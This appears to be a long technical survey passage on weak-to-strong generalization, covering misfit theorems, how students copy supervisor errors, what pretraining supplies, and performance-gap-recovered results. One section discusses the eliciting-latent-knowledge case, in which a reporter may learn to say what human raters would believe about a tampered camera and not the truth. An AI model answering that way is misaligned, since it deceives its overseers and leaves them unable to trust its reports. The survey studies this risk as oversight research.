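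Lang and colleagues measure how much the mislabelled inputs mix with correctly labelled ones by a number c, the expansion. With c = 0.85, if a student is right and consistent on 90% of the correctly labelled reviews, at least 76% of the mislabelled reviews have a paraphrase in that group. If the student gives each review the same answer as its paraphrases, it will be right on those mislabelled reviews as well. For a student that is always consistent in this way, and for data that meet the theorem's other conditions,

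student error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the supervisor's error rate. Without any assumption about expansion, the best general bound is the disagreement plus the whole of α. Once c is above two thirds, the last term is negative, so the student must be closer to the truth than to the labels it learned from.

In the experiment on IMDb film reviews, the student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text representation. The figures are the worst of five training runs.

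| True class of review | Expansion c | Supervisor error | Student error, labelled reviews | Student error, unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the errors on negative reviews and none, on balance, on positive ones, where the measured expansion was lower. The theory predicted this difference, with a tighter version of the bound giving 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones. Coverage expansion occurred in both classes, since guessing would be wrong half the time. The test was small and used a deliberately crude supervisor, but it shows both success and failure in a single student.

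### Misfit without convexity

Squared error and convex sets suit regression better than classification. Language models output probabilities, and the step that makes those probabilities add up to one usually makes the set of possible models non-convex. According to Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the misfit result to Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes squared error and the KL divergence, but still needed a convex set. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, by Xu and colleagues, removes both this condition and the requirement that the student can represent the truth.

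Their inequality has an extra term, which can cancel the gain:

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit + residual

All the terms are averages over both inputs and the randomness of training. For squared error, the residual comes from the same cross term as in the derivation above. It is twice the product of two root-mean-square distances, from the student to the truth and from the student to a hypothetical average teacher. That teacher's prediction is the average of the predictions of all the supervisors that different training runs might have produced, each weighted by its probability given the resulting student.

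If the student matches this average teacher, the residual is zero and the student improves on its supervisor by the full misfit. As with averaging, the student drops errors that came from chance in one supervisor's training but keeps those that every such supervisor would make. Xu and colleagues give a regression example in which the residual shrinks to zero as the student grows, while the misfit stays above zero. Outside such examples, the residual may be larger than the misfit, in which case the inequality does not guarantee any improvement.

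### Only the errors that get through matter

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) generalizes the projection example to any linear learning rule, such as fitting a final layer on top of a fixed representation. Because the rule is linear, a student trained on the truth plus the supervisor's error learns the sum of what it would learn from each alone. A supervisor's value therefore depends on what the student learns from its errors. In one of the paper's constructions, supervisors with the same mean squared error of 5 produce students with an error of either 3 or 6, depending on whether the largest error lies outside what the student can represent.

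This makes a supervisor's accuracy a poor guide to its usefulness. Measuring the misfit instead requires no true labels, but Li and Cai show that unlabelled data is not enough to determine whether training on weak labels has helped.

Their counterexample has three independent components, of which the student can learn only the first two. The supervisor is (2, 1, 1), so the student becomes (2, 1, 0) and the misfit is 1. The truth could be either of two things:

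| Truth | Supervisor error | Student error | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 1) | 3.25 | 4.25 | worse by 1 |
| (−0.5, 0, −1) | 11.25 | 8.25 | better by 3 |

The inputs, weak labels, trained student and misfit are identical in both cases. In the first, the component that the student discarded was correct. The student cannot represent the truth in either case, which violates one of the conditions of the misfit theorem. If we knew that the student could represent the truth, we could infer the gain from the misfit, but we cannot determine from the unlabelled data whether it can.

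Some true labels would resolve this, and Li and Cai prove that the number needed depends on how many relevant directions remain unsettled, which may be far fewer than the student's features. Burns and colleagues had true labels for grading, so they could measure the gain, but if nobody can reliably judge the answers, it's hard to see where such labels would come from. The result also covers only linear learning rules, which excludes full fine-tuning of a language model.

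### What the experiments show about copying

Burns and colleagues measured imitation in three ways.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tracked the student's accuracy on true labels during training. When supervisor and student were close in size, accuracy usually kept rising. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first, then fell well before the student had seen every training example once. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes examples it sees repeatedly, can't explain that decline. The student was learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors and applying it to new inputs. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added about 5 percentage points to the performance gap recovered (PGR) in reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires true labels.

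*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also measures how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer on test questions. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that is always right agrees with it 70% of the time. A student that agrees with it 80% of the time must repeat at least a third of its errors. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, for all three kinds of task and all model sizes, so the students copied some of the supervisor's errors, but not all of them.

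In the third measurement, larger students agreed less with their supervisors than smaller students did, most clearly on questions the supervisor got wrong. If capacity determined how closely a student copies its supervisor, one would expect larger students to agree more. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

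### Do enough labels bring imitation back?

A naive Bayesian argument suggests that weak-to-strong generalization must eventually fail, because a student that can represent its supervisor should end up imitating it once it has enough labels. A student may avoid this for a while if it can represent every hypothesis the supervisor considers but not the supervisor's particular mixture of them. However, a sufficiently strong student could represent the mixture too.

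For students that can represent the supervisor, the theory largely supports the objection and gives "enough" a precise meaning. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a linear regression in which supervisor and student fit the same p coefficients by the same training method, with no early stopping and no penalty on large coefficients. If the student gets p or more weak labels, it recovers the supervisor's coefficients exactly and so does not improve on them. With m < p labels, it keeps only an m-dimensional part of the supervisor's coefficients and sets the rest to zero. The part it keeps tends to lie along the directions in which the inputs vary most. If those directions contain relatively more of the true signal and less of the supervisor's error, the student improves on the supervisor.

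The number of labels the student needs to improve on its supervisor depends on how the inputs vary. If they vary equally in all directions, the truth and the supervisor's error shrink together, and the student never improves on its supervisor. If the variation falls off slowly from one direction to the next, a number of labels equal to any fixed fraction of p below 1 produces a gain as the problem grows. If it falls off faster, that fraction has to exceed a threshold.

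Zeinalpour and Najafi also study a student with more features than its supervisor. If labels are scarcer than the student's features, the student improves only when the number of labels is within a bounded range. If features are scarcer, more labels do no harm, because the limited features prevent the student from learning some of the supervisor's error. If both are plentiful, the student again copies its supervisor exactly. They cite an earlier study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually drove the student's advantage toward zero even though the capability gap remained large.

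The length of training matters in a similar way. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse a nonlinear student trained on artificial images that contain an easy clue to the label, a hard clue, or both. The supervisor can use only the easy clues, so it guesses on images with only hard ones. With plenty of data, the student reaches nearly zero error early in training, while it still disagrees with many of the supervisor's labels. This requires the images with both clues, because the supervisor labels them using the easy clue and the student can learn the hard clue from them. When Oh and colleagues kept training until the student fit every one of the supervisor's labels, its error rose back to about the supervisor's level.

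Even with unlimited labels, however, a student does not necessarily imitate its supervisor exactly. The basic misfit theorem assumes unlimited labels, and the student in the projection example never learns the supervisor's second coordinate. The objection holds only if the student can represent the supervisor's errors and the training method lets it fit them.

Regularization, which penalizes large coefficients, can stop the student from fitting its supervisor's errors. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that regularizing the student can compensate for regularizing the supervisor too little. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, find cases where the student's error shrinks at the best possible rate even though the supervisor's error doesn't shrink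 as its data grow. A Bayesian student could get similar protection by treating each weak label as soft evidence and capping the labels' total weight.

Without true labels, it is hard to choose how closely the student should fit the weak labels. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that using true accuracy to decide when to stop training gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) 10 points higher than using agreement with the weak labels.

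The finding that larger students copy fewer errors doesn't necessarily contradict the objection, which concerns what happens as labels accumulate, because these students had limited data. In the linear models, the student starts to imitate its supervisor when there are more labels than dimensions, so adding dimensions without adding labels moves the student further from that point. This may partly explain the trend, although fine-tuning a language model differs from linear regression.

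Imitation could also begin much earlier. Wu and Sahai expect that if the supervisor's mistaken direction is itself moderately prominent among the strong model's features, the student will eventually copy it even when features still outnumber labels. Burns and colleagues worry that students may imitate human supervisors more readily than weak models. Their strong models had not learned in pretraining to predict small models' mistakes, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. When the researchers created artificial errors with an obvious pattern, such as mislabelling the longest prompts, students overfitted much faster than they did to a real weak model's errors. If human errors are as easy to recognize as the length of a prompt, larger students may copy more of them.

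## What pretraining supplies and what the labels supply

A student can avoid some of its supervisor's errors even without pretraining. Strong language models also start with a great deal of relevant knowledge. Burns and colleagues reason that a model that can write complicated code should also know whether the code follows the user's instructions, so the weak supervisor has to elicit that knowledge rather than teach it.

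### Selecting a concept takes few labels

Suppose a model already represents 1,024 concepts, and the labels are equally likely to be about any of them. Picking out the right one takes 10 bits. If the labels are yes or no and random error makes 30% of them wrong, each label carries at most

1 − H(0.3) = 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits

where H(0.3) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. Ten bits therefore take at least 85 labels. In practice it takes somewhat more: if any two concepts disagree on a random half of the inputs, about 270 labels are enough for the best-fitting concept to be the right one 99% of the time.

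A model that lacked the concept would need far more examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) compares teaching to collecting a full set of coupons. If a task has n separate parts and each example shows one at random, a learner needs an average of n × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) examples to see every part. For 1,000 parts, that is about 7,500 examples, even if every label is correct.

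Donoway and colleagues also point out that one example can sometimes be enough to identify the task. A model that reads "What is 2 + 2?" might answer "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and a single example may show which kind of answer the user wants. This is consistent with the 85-label minimum, which concerns the average label. If only one of the 1,024 concepts predicts "yes" to some question, a reliable "yes" provides all 10 bits, but the chance of getting one is only 1 in 1,024, so the answer provides about 0.01 bits on average. If 30% of labels are randomly wrong, a "yes" raises that concept's probability from 1 in 1,024 to only about 1 in 439.

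Accuracy before training doesn't show whether a model needs eliciting or teaching, because a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same score. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure in bits, the excess description length. Just before the model trains on each label, they record how many bits it takes to encode that label using the model's prediction. They add these up and subtract the bits the finished model would need for the same number of new examples. Suppose a model guesses on its first 10 yes-or-no examples, which takes 1 bit per label, and needs 0.1 bits per label from then on. After 100 examples, the total is 19 bits, the finished model would need 10, and the excess is 9. If the model had guessed on its first 1,000 examples, the excess would have been 900. Donoway and colleagues develop the measure on toy models and leave the tests on language models to a companion paper.

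Labels also differ in usefulness, since a label can help to choose between two concepts only if they give different answers for that input. If two concepts disagree on one input in a hundred, it takes about 2,000 labels with 30% random error to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the right one, compared with about 40 if they disagree on half the inputs. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala also trace the effect to particular examples, similar to Oh and colleagues' images with both an easy and a hard clue. They find these examples in real data by looking for inputs that the supervisor labels confidently but that also resemble hard ones. The amount of overlap between easy and hard clues predicted how well weak-to-strong generalization worked, and choosing data sources with more overlap improved it.

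### What the models already represent

Burns and colleagues used prompting to test what pretrained models already knew. On seven language tasks, they gave models a written instruction, such as to answer 1 if the proposed answer to a science question is correct and 0 otherwise, with either no examples or five correctly labelled ones. They compared the results with fine-tuning on true labels. Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes but improved sharply for the largest, where prompting with five examples rivalled fine-tuning on many tasks. Five yes-or-no labels carry at most 5 bits, so nearly all of this ability must have come from pretraining.

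Accuracy fell when the five labels came from a weak supervisor instead, but the largest students still roughly matched or beat students given ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. If 30% of those five labels were wrong at random, together they would carry about 0.6 bits, so most of the information about which task to do presumably came from the written instruction.

Weak labels can also do harm. The GPT-4-family models had seen chess games in pretraining, so they could attempt the chess puzzles without fine-tuning. Some large students did worse after fine-tuning on labels from much weaker supervisors than they did before it. The PGR doesn't measure this drop because it leaves out the student's performance before fine-tuning.

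A linear probe is another way to look for existing knowledge. It is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, so it works well only if the model already represents the answer in a simple form. Burns and colleagues compared three procedures on a set of language tasks:

| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train a probe on the base model with true labels | 72% |
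| Fine-tune on weak labels, then train a probe with true labels | 78% |
| Fine-tune the whole model on true labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels therefore closed 60% of the gap between the first procedure and the third. The probe that scored 78% learned from true labels, and ordinary weak-to-strong students, which learn only from weak labels, scored noticeably lower. After fine-tuning on weak labels, the model's activations contained more information about the right answers than its outputs expressed.

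The base model already represented the concept, but not in a fully linear form. Training on weak labels made the representation more linear, so the labels seem to have done more than select a finished concept.

The pretraining text may have contained all these language tasks in some form, which weakens them as evidence. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with images. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet. The students were linear classifiers on top of networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without class labels. The researchers tested them on another 10,000 photographs.

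| Student's network | Supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

A DINO network can't learn the names of the classes from pretraining, but it can learn to represent similar images similarly. The labels then attach names to existing groupings, much as a student can use a few labels to identify which of two groups of questions has the answer "yes". The experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism, though, because a linear classifier on a frozen network may also outperform its supervisor by failing to fit some of the supervisor's errors.

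### Pretraining as a warm start

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao and colleagues analyse a mathematical model in which a student without pretraining fails completely. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and the true answer is f(v\*·x), where v\* is a direction in d-dimensional space and f is a curve such as z³ − 3z. They choose f to have no overall linear or quadratic trend, which makes the direction hard to find. The supervisor uses the same curve with a somewhat wrong direction. The student adjusts its direction by gradient descent on a number of examples proportional to d.

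1. **Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction and stays lost.** A random direction has a correlation of about 1/√d with the right one, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. Noise from individual examples swamps so faint a signal, and the student makes no progress. This is true even with correct labels, so the strong ceiling is itself worse than the weak supervisor.
2. **Pretraining provides a direction.** The inputs vary more along one direction than along any other. Principal component analysis, which stands in for pretraining, finds this direction from unlabelled inputs. If it is close enough to v\*, the student starts inside a region where training works.
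3. **The weak labels choose the sign.** Principal component analysis can't tell a direction from its opposite, so the student takes whichever fits the weak labels better. This choice is worth one bit.
4. **Further training brings the student closer to the truth, up to a point.** If D is the student's distance from v\*, the pull toward v\* is at least μD² − φD, where μ measures how sharply the loss curves and φ is a limit on the supervisor's bias. The guaranteed pull is positive only while D is greater than φ/μ. With μ = 1 and φ = 0.3, guaranteed progress stops at a distance of 0.3, and random variation between examples can stop it sooner.

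The theorem limits the student's distance from the truth but doesn't compare it with the supervisor's. It can guarantee that the student improves on the supervisor only when the supervisor's direction lies outside the region. A student that used that direction would fit every weak label, so there would be no pull. If the direction were inside the region, the inequality would then imply that the supervisor is at most φ/μ from the truth, which is where guaranteed progress stops. But the student starts inside the region, so once it has the right sign, it is already closer to the truth than a supervisor outside it. In the cases that the theorem covers, the student's advantage therefore comes from pretraining.

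The labels play a larger role in the simulations. With d = 200 and a supervisor whose direction had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, students that started with correlations of 0.7 or 0.9 improved rapidly, then slowly drifted back toward the supervisor's level over 2,000 steps. A student that started at 0.1 never beat the supervisor. In a separate test, students that started with an alignment of only 0.4, below the supervisor's, did overtake it when the step size was right. Training also seems to work over a much larger region than the proof guarantees. For three example curves, the guaranteed region extends 0.6° to 6.1° from the truth, depending on the curve, while the simulations suggest about 50°.

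Yao and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real language models. They used Pythia and OLMo, open models whose developers published checkpoints (saved snapshots) from throughout pretraining. The students were 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and 317 of an OLMo model with 7 billion, and the supervisors were one-billion-parameter models from the same families. The task was to predict which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless, with 4,000 weakly labelled examples for training and 4,000 for testing.

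The earliest checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 from Pythia, did not show weak-to-strong generalization. Accuracy rose as pretraining continued, then levelled off and fluctuated. Yao and colleagues attribute the plateau to errors in the weak labels, in line with their theory.

They also trained a linear probe with true labels on each checkpoint and measured its accuracy. They compared how well probe accuracy and ordinary evaluation loss predicted the student's accuracy over the first 50 checkpoints. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for.

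| Student and task | R² with probe accuracy | R² with evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The probe was the better predictor in three of the four cases. But the students were themselves linear output layers on frozen networks, so a probe trained on true labels comes close to measuring the best performance they could reach. This makes the correlation less surprising. Many other properties of a model also improve early in pretraining.

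The checkpoints show that the effect depends on pretraining in these models, but not that pretraining is always necessary. Yao and colleagues limit their claim of necessity to language models.

### Finding a direction within a known subspace

In Awano and Suzuki's setup, by contrast, the strong model starts with only the right subspace and has to learn the right direction from the weak labels.

The true reward in their theory is a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on a single direction. The weak supervisor is a small network that has specialized in one of these tasks and has nearly the right direction for it. The strong model has a separate group of neurons for each task. Training repeats three steps:

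1. The strong model generates an input, which nearly always lies in the subspace for the target task.
2. The weak supervisor scores it, and the training algorithm puts the score through a nonlinear formula.
3. The strong model's neurons shift slightly in response to the transformed score.

The formula matters because the reward may have no simple trend pointing in the right direction. Let z be the alignment between a neuron and that direction, and let p be the order of the lowest trend in the reward. Ordinary training on the true reward increases z at a rate proportional to z^(p − 1), while training on the transformed scores increases it at a rate proportional to z. In a subspace of 100 dimensions, z starts at about 0.1. If p is 4, ordinary training begins at a rate of 0.001 and the transformed version at 0.1, which is 100 times faster.

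The student needs few examples to find the direction, partly because the weak supervisor has already found it. In the earlier example, with 10,000 dimensions and a 100-dimensional subspace, the student needed about 1,000 examples. If p is 4, the theory gives about 10 billion examples for training the supervisor, again leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The weak labels reflect what the supervisor learned from those examples, and the student's prior narrows its search to the subspace.

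Awano and Suzuki also prove that the student keeps what it has learned about other tasks if those tasks occupy enough neurons relative to their weight in the reward. Their student surpasses its supervisor in this sense, since the supervisor has learned only one task. In a simulation with two related tasks, neurons for the target task reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction in 10,000 steps, and neurons for the other task stayed aligned with their own direction at about 1.0. Standard fine-tuning on the true reward had not finished learning the target task after 20 million steps, and by then many of the other task's neurons had drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction.

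That comparison doesn't show that weak labels are better than true ones, because the standard method also drew its inputs from the whole space and did not transform the labels. Awano and Suzuki attribute the difference to the algorithm. All their experiments use artificial data, and their proof covers the directions the neurons learn but not how the final layer combines them into a reward.

In Yao and colleagues' theory, the prior supplies a direction that the labels improve, whereas in Awano and Suzuki's, it supplies a set of possible directions and the labels identify one. The probe results suggest that real language models fall between the two, with concepts that are present after pretraining but still need some refinement.

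### When two concepts fit every label

Labels can't select between two concepts that agree on every training example. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where this could be dangerous. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and one part of it predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the camera, so the predicted video looks fine even though the diamond is gone. To predict the video correctly, the system must represent the tampering somehow. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it only on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

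Christiano and colleagues consider two things that the reporter might learn:

- The direct translator converts the system's own picture of the situation into an answer.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as the answer.

In the simple situations, people are right, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. They differ only when the video fools people. The labels therefore don't favor the direct translator over the other reporter, but the data processing inequality doesn't rule it out, because information about the diamond reaches the reporter through the predictor.

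Bayes' rule makes this precise. Write T for "the labels follow the truth" and S for "the labels follow what the rater would say". Then

odds of T over S after the labels = odds before × P(labels | T) / P(labels | S)

If both concepts fit every label equally well, the fraction is 1, so prior odds of 100 to 1 for or against the truth are still 100 to 1 after a million labels.

Christiano and colleagues point out that rater mistakes favour S, because the human simulator reproduces them. Suppose the student treats 30% of labels as random errors. Each false label that matches what a rater would say then favours S by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Six such labels are enough to overturn odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the truth. Random errors don't have this effect, because they match neither concept.

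It is unclear which concept the prior would favour. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translating is the most natural way to answer, since the system must already understand the situation to predict the video. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers cases where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. In those cases, a training method that favours simplicity or speed would favour the simulator. One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict from what a person can see. This can fail because a reporter could use the system's internal state merely as a source of randomness and describe some possible situation consistent with the video.

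An experiment by Burns and colleagues shows how much the ease of imitation matters. They added a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak supervisor's verdict and asked for the student's own view. The student could then copy the supervisor without knowing how it made its mistakes. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. In both versions, copying the supervisor fits the weak labels better than answering truthfully, so the drop must come from how easily the student can copy.

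Training only on cases that people can label correctly doesn't guarantee good performance on harder cases either. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on the correct solutions to easy chess puzzles and tested them on puzzles of all levels. The models improved on the test puzzles as a whole, but on the hardest ones they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. Whether a concept extends from easy cases to hard ones seems to depend on the task.

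### Two differences from human supervision

Burns and colleagues concede that their experiments differ in two ways from people supervising models more capable than themselves. Each difference could make the real problem harder.

The first worry is that students will imitate people more readily than they imitate small models. In terms of Bayes' rule, the prior odds of "what the rater would say" over "what is true" may be much higher when the rater is a person.

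The second is the human-level work in the pretraining text, which almost certainly includes simple science questions like those in one of the test datasets. If a model knows something that no person knows, it can't have read people stating it. It may have learned it indirectly, in a form that is harder to elicit, and the truth would then start with lower odds.

The image experiment partly addresses the second difference, because the students had never seen a class label. But it used categories that people recognize and name, so it is only weak evidence about knowledge beyond human ability. The experiment doesn't address the first difference, because the students' pretraining hadn't taught them to predict AlexNet's mistakes.

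### What text can and cannot settle about values

In one respect, pretraining seems well suited to supplying values, because people have written a great deal about them. Even if raters can't spot an invented clause in a contract summary, pretraining text leaves little doubt that people who ask for a summary don't want invented clauses.

The same text is also inconsistent. It describes what people say they want, what they choose, what they praise in others and what different moral traditions require. Some of these conflicts are real disagreements rather than errors that would average out. A hunter and a vegetarian may each describe their own values accurately. A model can learn both descriptions, but the labels or a written instruction have to specify whose values should count in a particular decision.

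Labels can distinguish between candidate accounts of what makes a response good only where those accounts disagree. Suppose there are eight equally likely accounts, so that choosing one takes 3 bits, and they all agree on 95% of the comparisons that raters make. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, identifying the right account takes at least about 500 labels, compared with 26 if every comparison were as informative as possible. Five hundred labels is still a small number. The harder problem is that raters may share a bias on the comparisons where the accounts disagree. If they consistently prefer the more fluent response there, more labels make the student more confident in the wrong account.

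The preference experiments can't show how a student would resolve such a conflict. In the ChatGPT comparisons that Burns and colleagues used, the "true" label records which response a human labeller preferred, so "what is better" and "what the rater would say" are the same by construction. A student with a PGR of 1 on that data could have learned either one.

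## How much of the performance gap is recovered

Students recover anywhere from almost none to almost all of the performance gap, depending on the task, the models and the training method. Some of the methods behind the highest figures use true answers from outside the weak labels, so improvements that come from those answers don't show how much a student could have recovered from the weak labels and its own prior.

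### Plain fine-tuning

On 22 language tasks, Burns and colleagues got a PGR above 0.2 from plain fine-tuning on weak labels, even when the student had many orders of magnitude more pretraining compute than its supervisor. The PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 0.5 for the largest students.

The results on chess puzzles were less encouraging. The weak label for each puzzle was the move to which the supervisor assigned the highest probability. With the smallest supervisors, the PGR was close to zero. It could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor and student were close in size, but for any given supervisor, it was lower with larger students.

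The students received no true labels. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training. They compared methods against true labels many times while developing them, so some information from those labels could have reached the students through the choice of method, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process. The results are therefore fairly clean evidence that a student can recover the missing accuracy by drawing on its prior, by averaging out random errors, or both.

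### A loss that rewards confidence

Burns and colleagues raised the PGR on language tasks by partly replacing the weak labels with the student's own answers. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the student's probabilities fit the labels. Their confidence loss keeps cross-entropy but changes what the student has to fit:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's current answer

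The weak label is a probability, while the student's answer is rounded to 0 or 1. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.4, which rounds to "no", ordinary fine-tuning would move the student toward 0.7. With α, the weight on the student's own rounded prediction, at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, so training makes the student more confident in its "no". Early in training, α is small and the weak labels dominate the target, which presumably lets the student learn the task before its own predictions get more weight.

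With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, and in a few cases their answers matched the correct labels more often than their training labels. For small students, the loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. It also did little when every prompt stated the supervisor's label, which made copying trivially easy, and the average PGR in that test was only 0.046.

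The student's own answers add no information about the truth beyond its prior and the weak labels. The loss only gives the prior more weight, which helps when the prior is better than the labels.

The method does use some information beyond the weak supervisor's labels. It sets the threshold for the student's answers so that half of each batch counts as "yes", rather than rounding at 0.5. This is appropriate because Burns and colleagues had used the true labels to balance the datasets, so that about half of the correct answers were "yes". Without a rule like this, a student could satisfy the confidence term by giving every question the same confident answer. The balancing made little difference in most cases and a significant one in a few, so it can't account for most of the gain.

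### Bootstrapping

Wide gaps between supervisor and student hurt the results in chess, so Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, in which the weak model labels data for a slightly larger model, that model labels data for a larger one, and so on up to the final student. The researchers used two intermediate models and a new set of 50,000 puzzles for each step.

A hypothetical example shows why this might work. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, and three successively larger models would solve 40%, 60% and 80% if they learned from true labels. If each model instead learns from the one before it and recovers half of the gap between that model's score and its own score with true labels, the three models solve 30%, 45% and 62.5%. The PGR for the whole chain is 0.71, compared with 0.5 for each step. If the largest model learned directly from the original supervisor with a PGR of 0.1,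 it would solve only 26%.

Bootstrapping raised the PGR on chess, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off with plain fine-tuning. The improvement was small on the language tasks, where a wider gap had not lowered the PGR.

The intermediate models had the same pretraining data as the final student, including chess games, so each could correct some of the errors in the labels it was trained on. They probably made it easier for the final student to use what it had already learned about chess, rather than adding new knowledge.

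### Replication on open models

The 2023 experiments used private models. EleutherAI's replication used models that anyone can download. Qwen1.5, with half a billion parameters, supervised Llama 3, which has 8 billion and comes from a different company. The PGR was positive on all 21 informative datasets.

The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average difference was not statistically significant. EleutherAI notes that this fits the earlier results, in which the loss made little difference to models of roughly this size and worked best when the gap between supervisor and student was much wider.

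EleutherAI also tried other ways of using the student's prior. In one, the trained student relabelled its own training set, and a fresh copy of the model was trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this did not consistently improve performance. In another, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the weak labels from the student's activations, then dropped the labels that differed most from its predictions. Training on the remaining labels did worse than training on all of them.

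The researchers suggest that plain fine-tuning may already bring out nearly everything a model of this size knows about these tasks, and warn that larger models might behave differently. The replication did not use true labels to train the students, so it is about as clean as the original.

### Keeping only the labels that are probably right

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports much higher figures. A trust function scores each weak label by how likely it is to be correct, and the student learns only from the highest-scoring labels. The trust function in the paper is a small neural network that takes the supervisor's internal activations at the end of its answer as input.

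Uzunoğlu and colleagues train the network on examples where they know whether the supervisor was right. For general-knowledge questions, they take these examples from one multiple-choice benchmark and then apply the trust function, unchanged, to five others. For mathematics, they also train on one dataset and apply the function to another, while for chess they use different puzzles from the same collection. The table shows results for some of the larger students, as percentages of questions or puzzles answered correctly.

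| Task, supervisor and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
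| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

In 11 of 16 comparisons across general knowledge and chess, filtered labels did at least as well as true labels, within statistical error. They fell short most clearly with the larger OLMo2 students in chess.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues call the transfer "near-lossless", but they measure it differently from the PGR. Their recovery figure starts from the student's accuracy before training:

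recovery = (trained student − untrained student) / (student trained on true labels − untrained student)

The choice of starting point greatly affects the result. In the first row of the table, the student trained on unfiltered labels has a recovery of 12% but a PGR of 0.83, because it started far ahead of its supervisor. Without any training, its PGR would have been 0.81. In chess, PGR instead understates recovery because every student starts at zero. The filtered OLMo2 student in the fourth row has a recovery of 76% but a PGR of 0.5.

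Filtering also changes what the experiment tests, because it removes most of the supervisor's errors and leaves the student few to overcome. The 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor answers about half of the general-knowledge questions correctly, but 98% of the labels that pass the filter are correct, as are 95% of the filtered chess labels.

That filter depends on true labels, even though they come from other questions. It also uses information missing from the weak labels, because the supervisor's activations contain signs that an answer may be wrong, and these don't appear in the answer itself. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, since the trust function takes information from an earlier point in the chain from truth to supervisor to label. The method would be hard to copy with a human supervisor, whose internal state nobody can read in this way. Uzunoğlu and colleagues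 acknowledge that it can't be used where no true labels exist, and they find that it works less well when the task format changes, for example from multiple choice to chess.

The unfiltered column is arguably better evidence against the strict reading of the information-loss argument. In its last row, a supervisor that solves 6.9% of puzzles produces a student that solves 38.1%. Some of that gain may come from learning how to present an answer, since every model scored zero before training.

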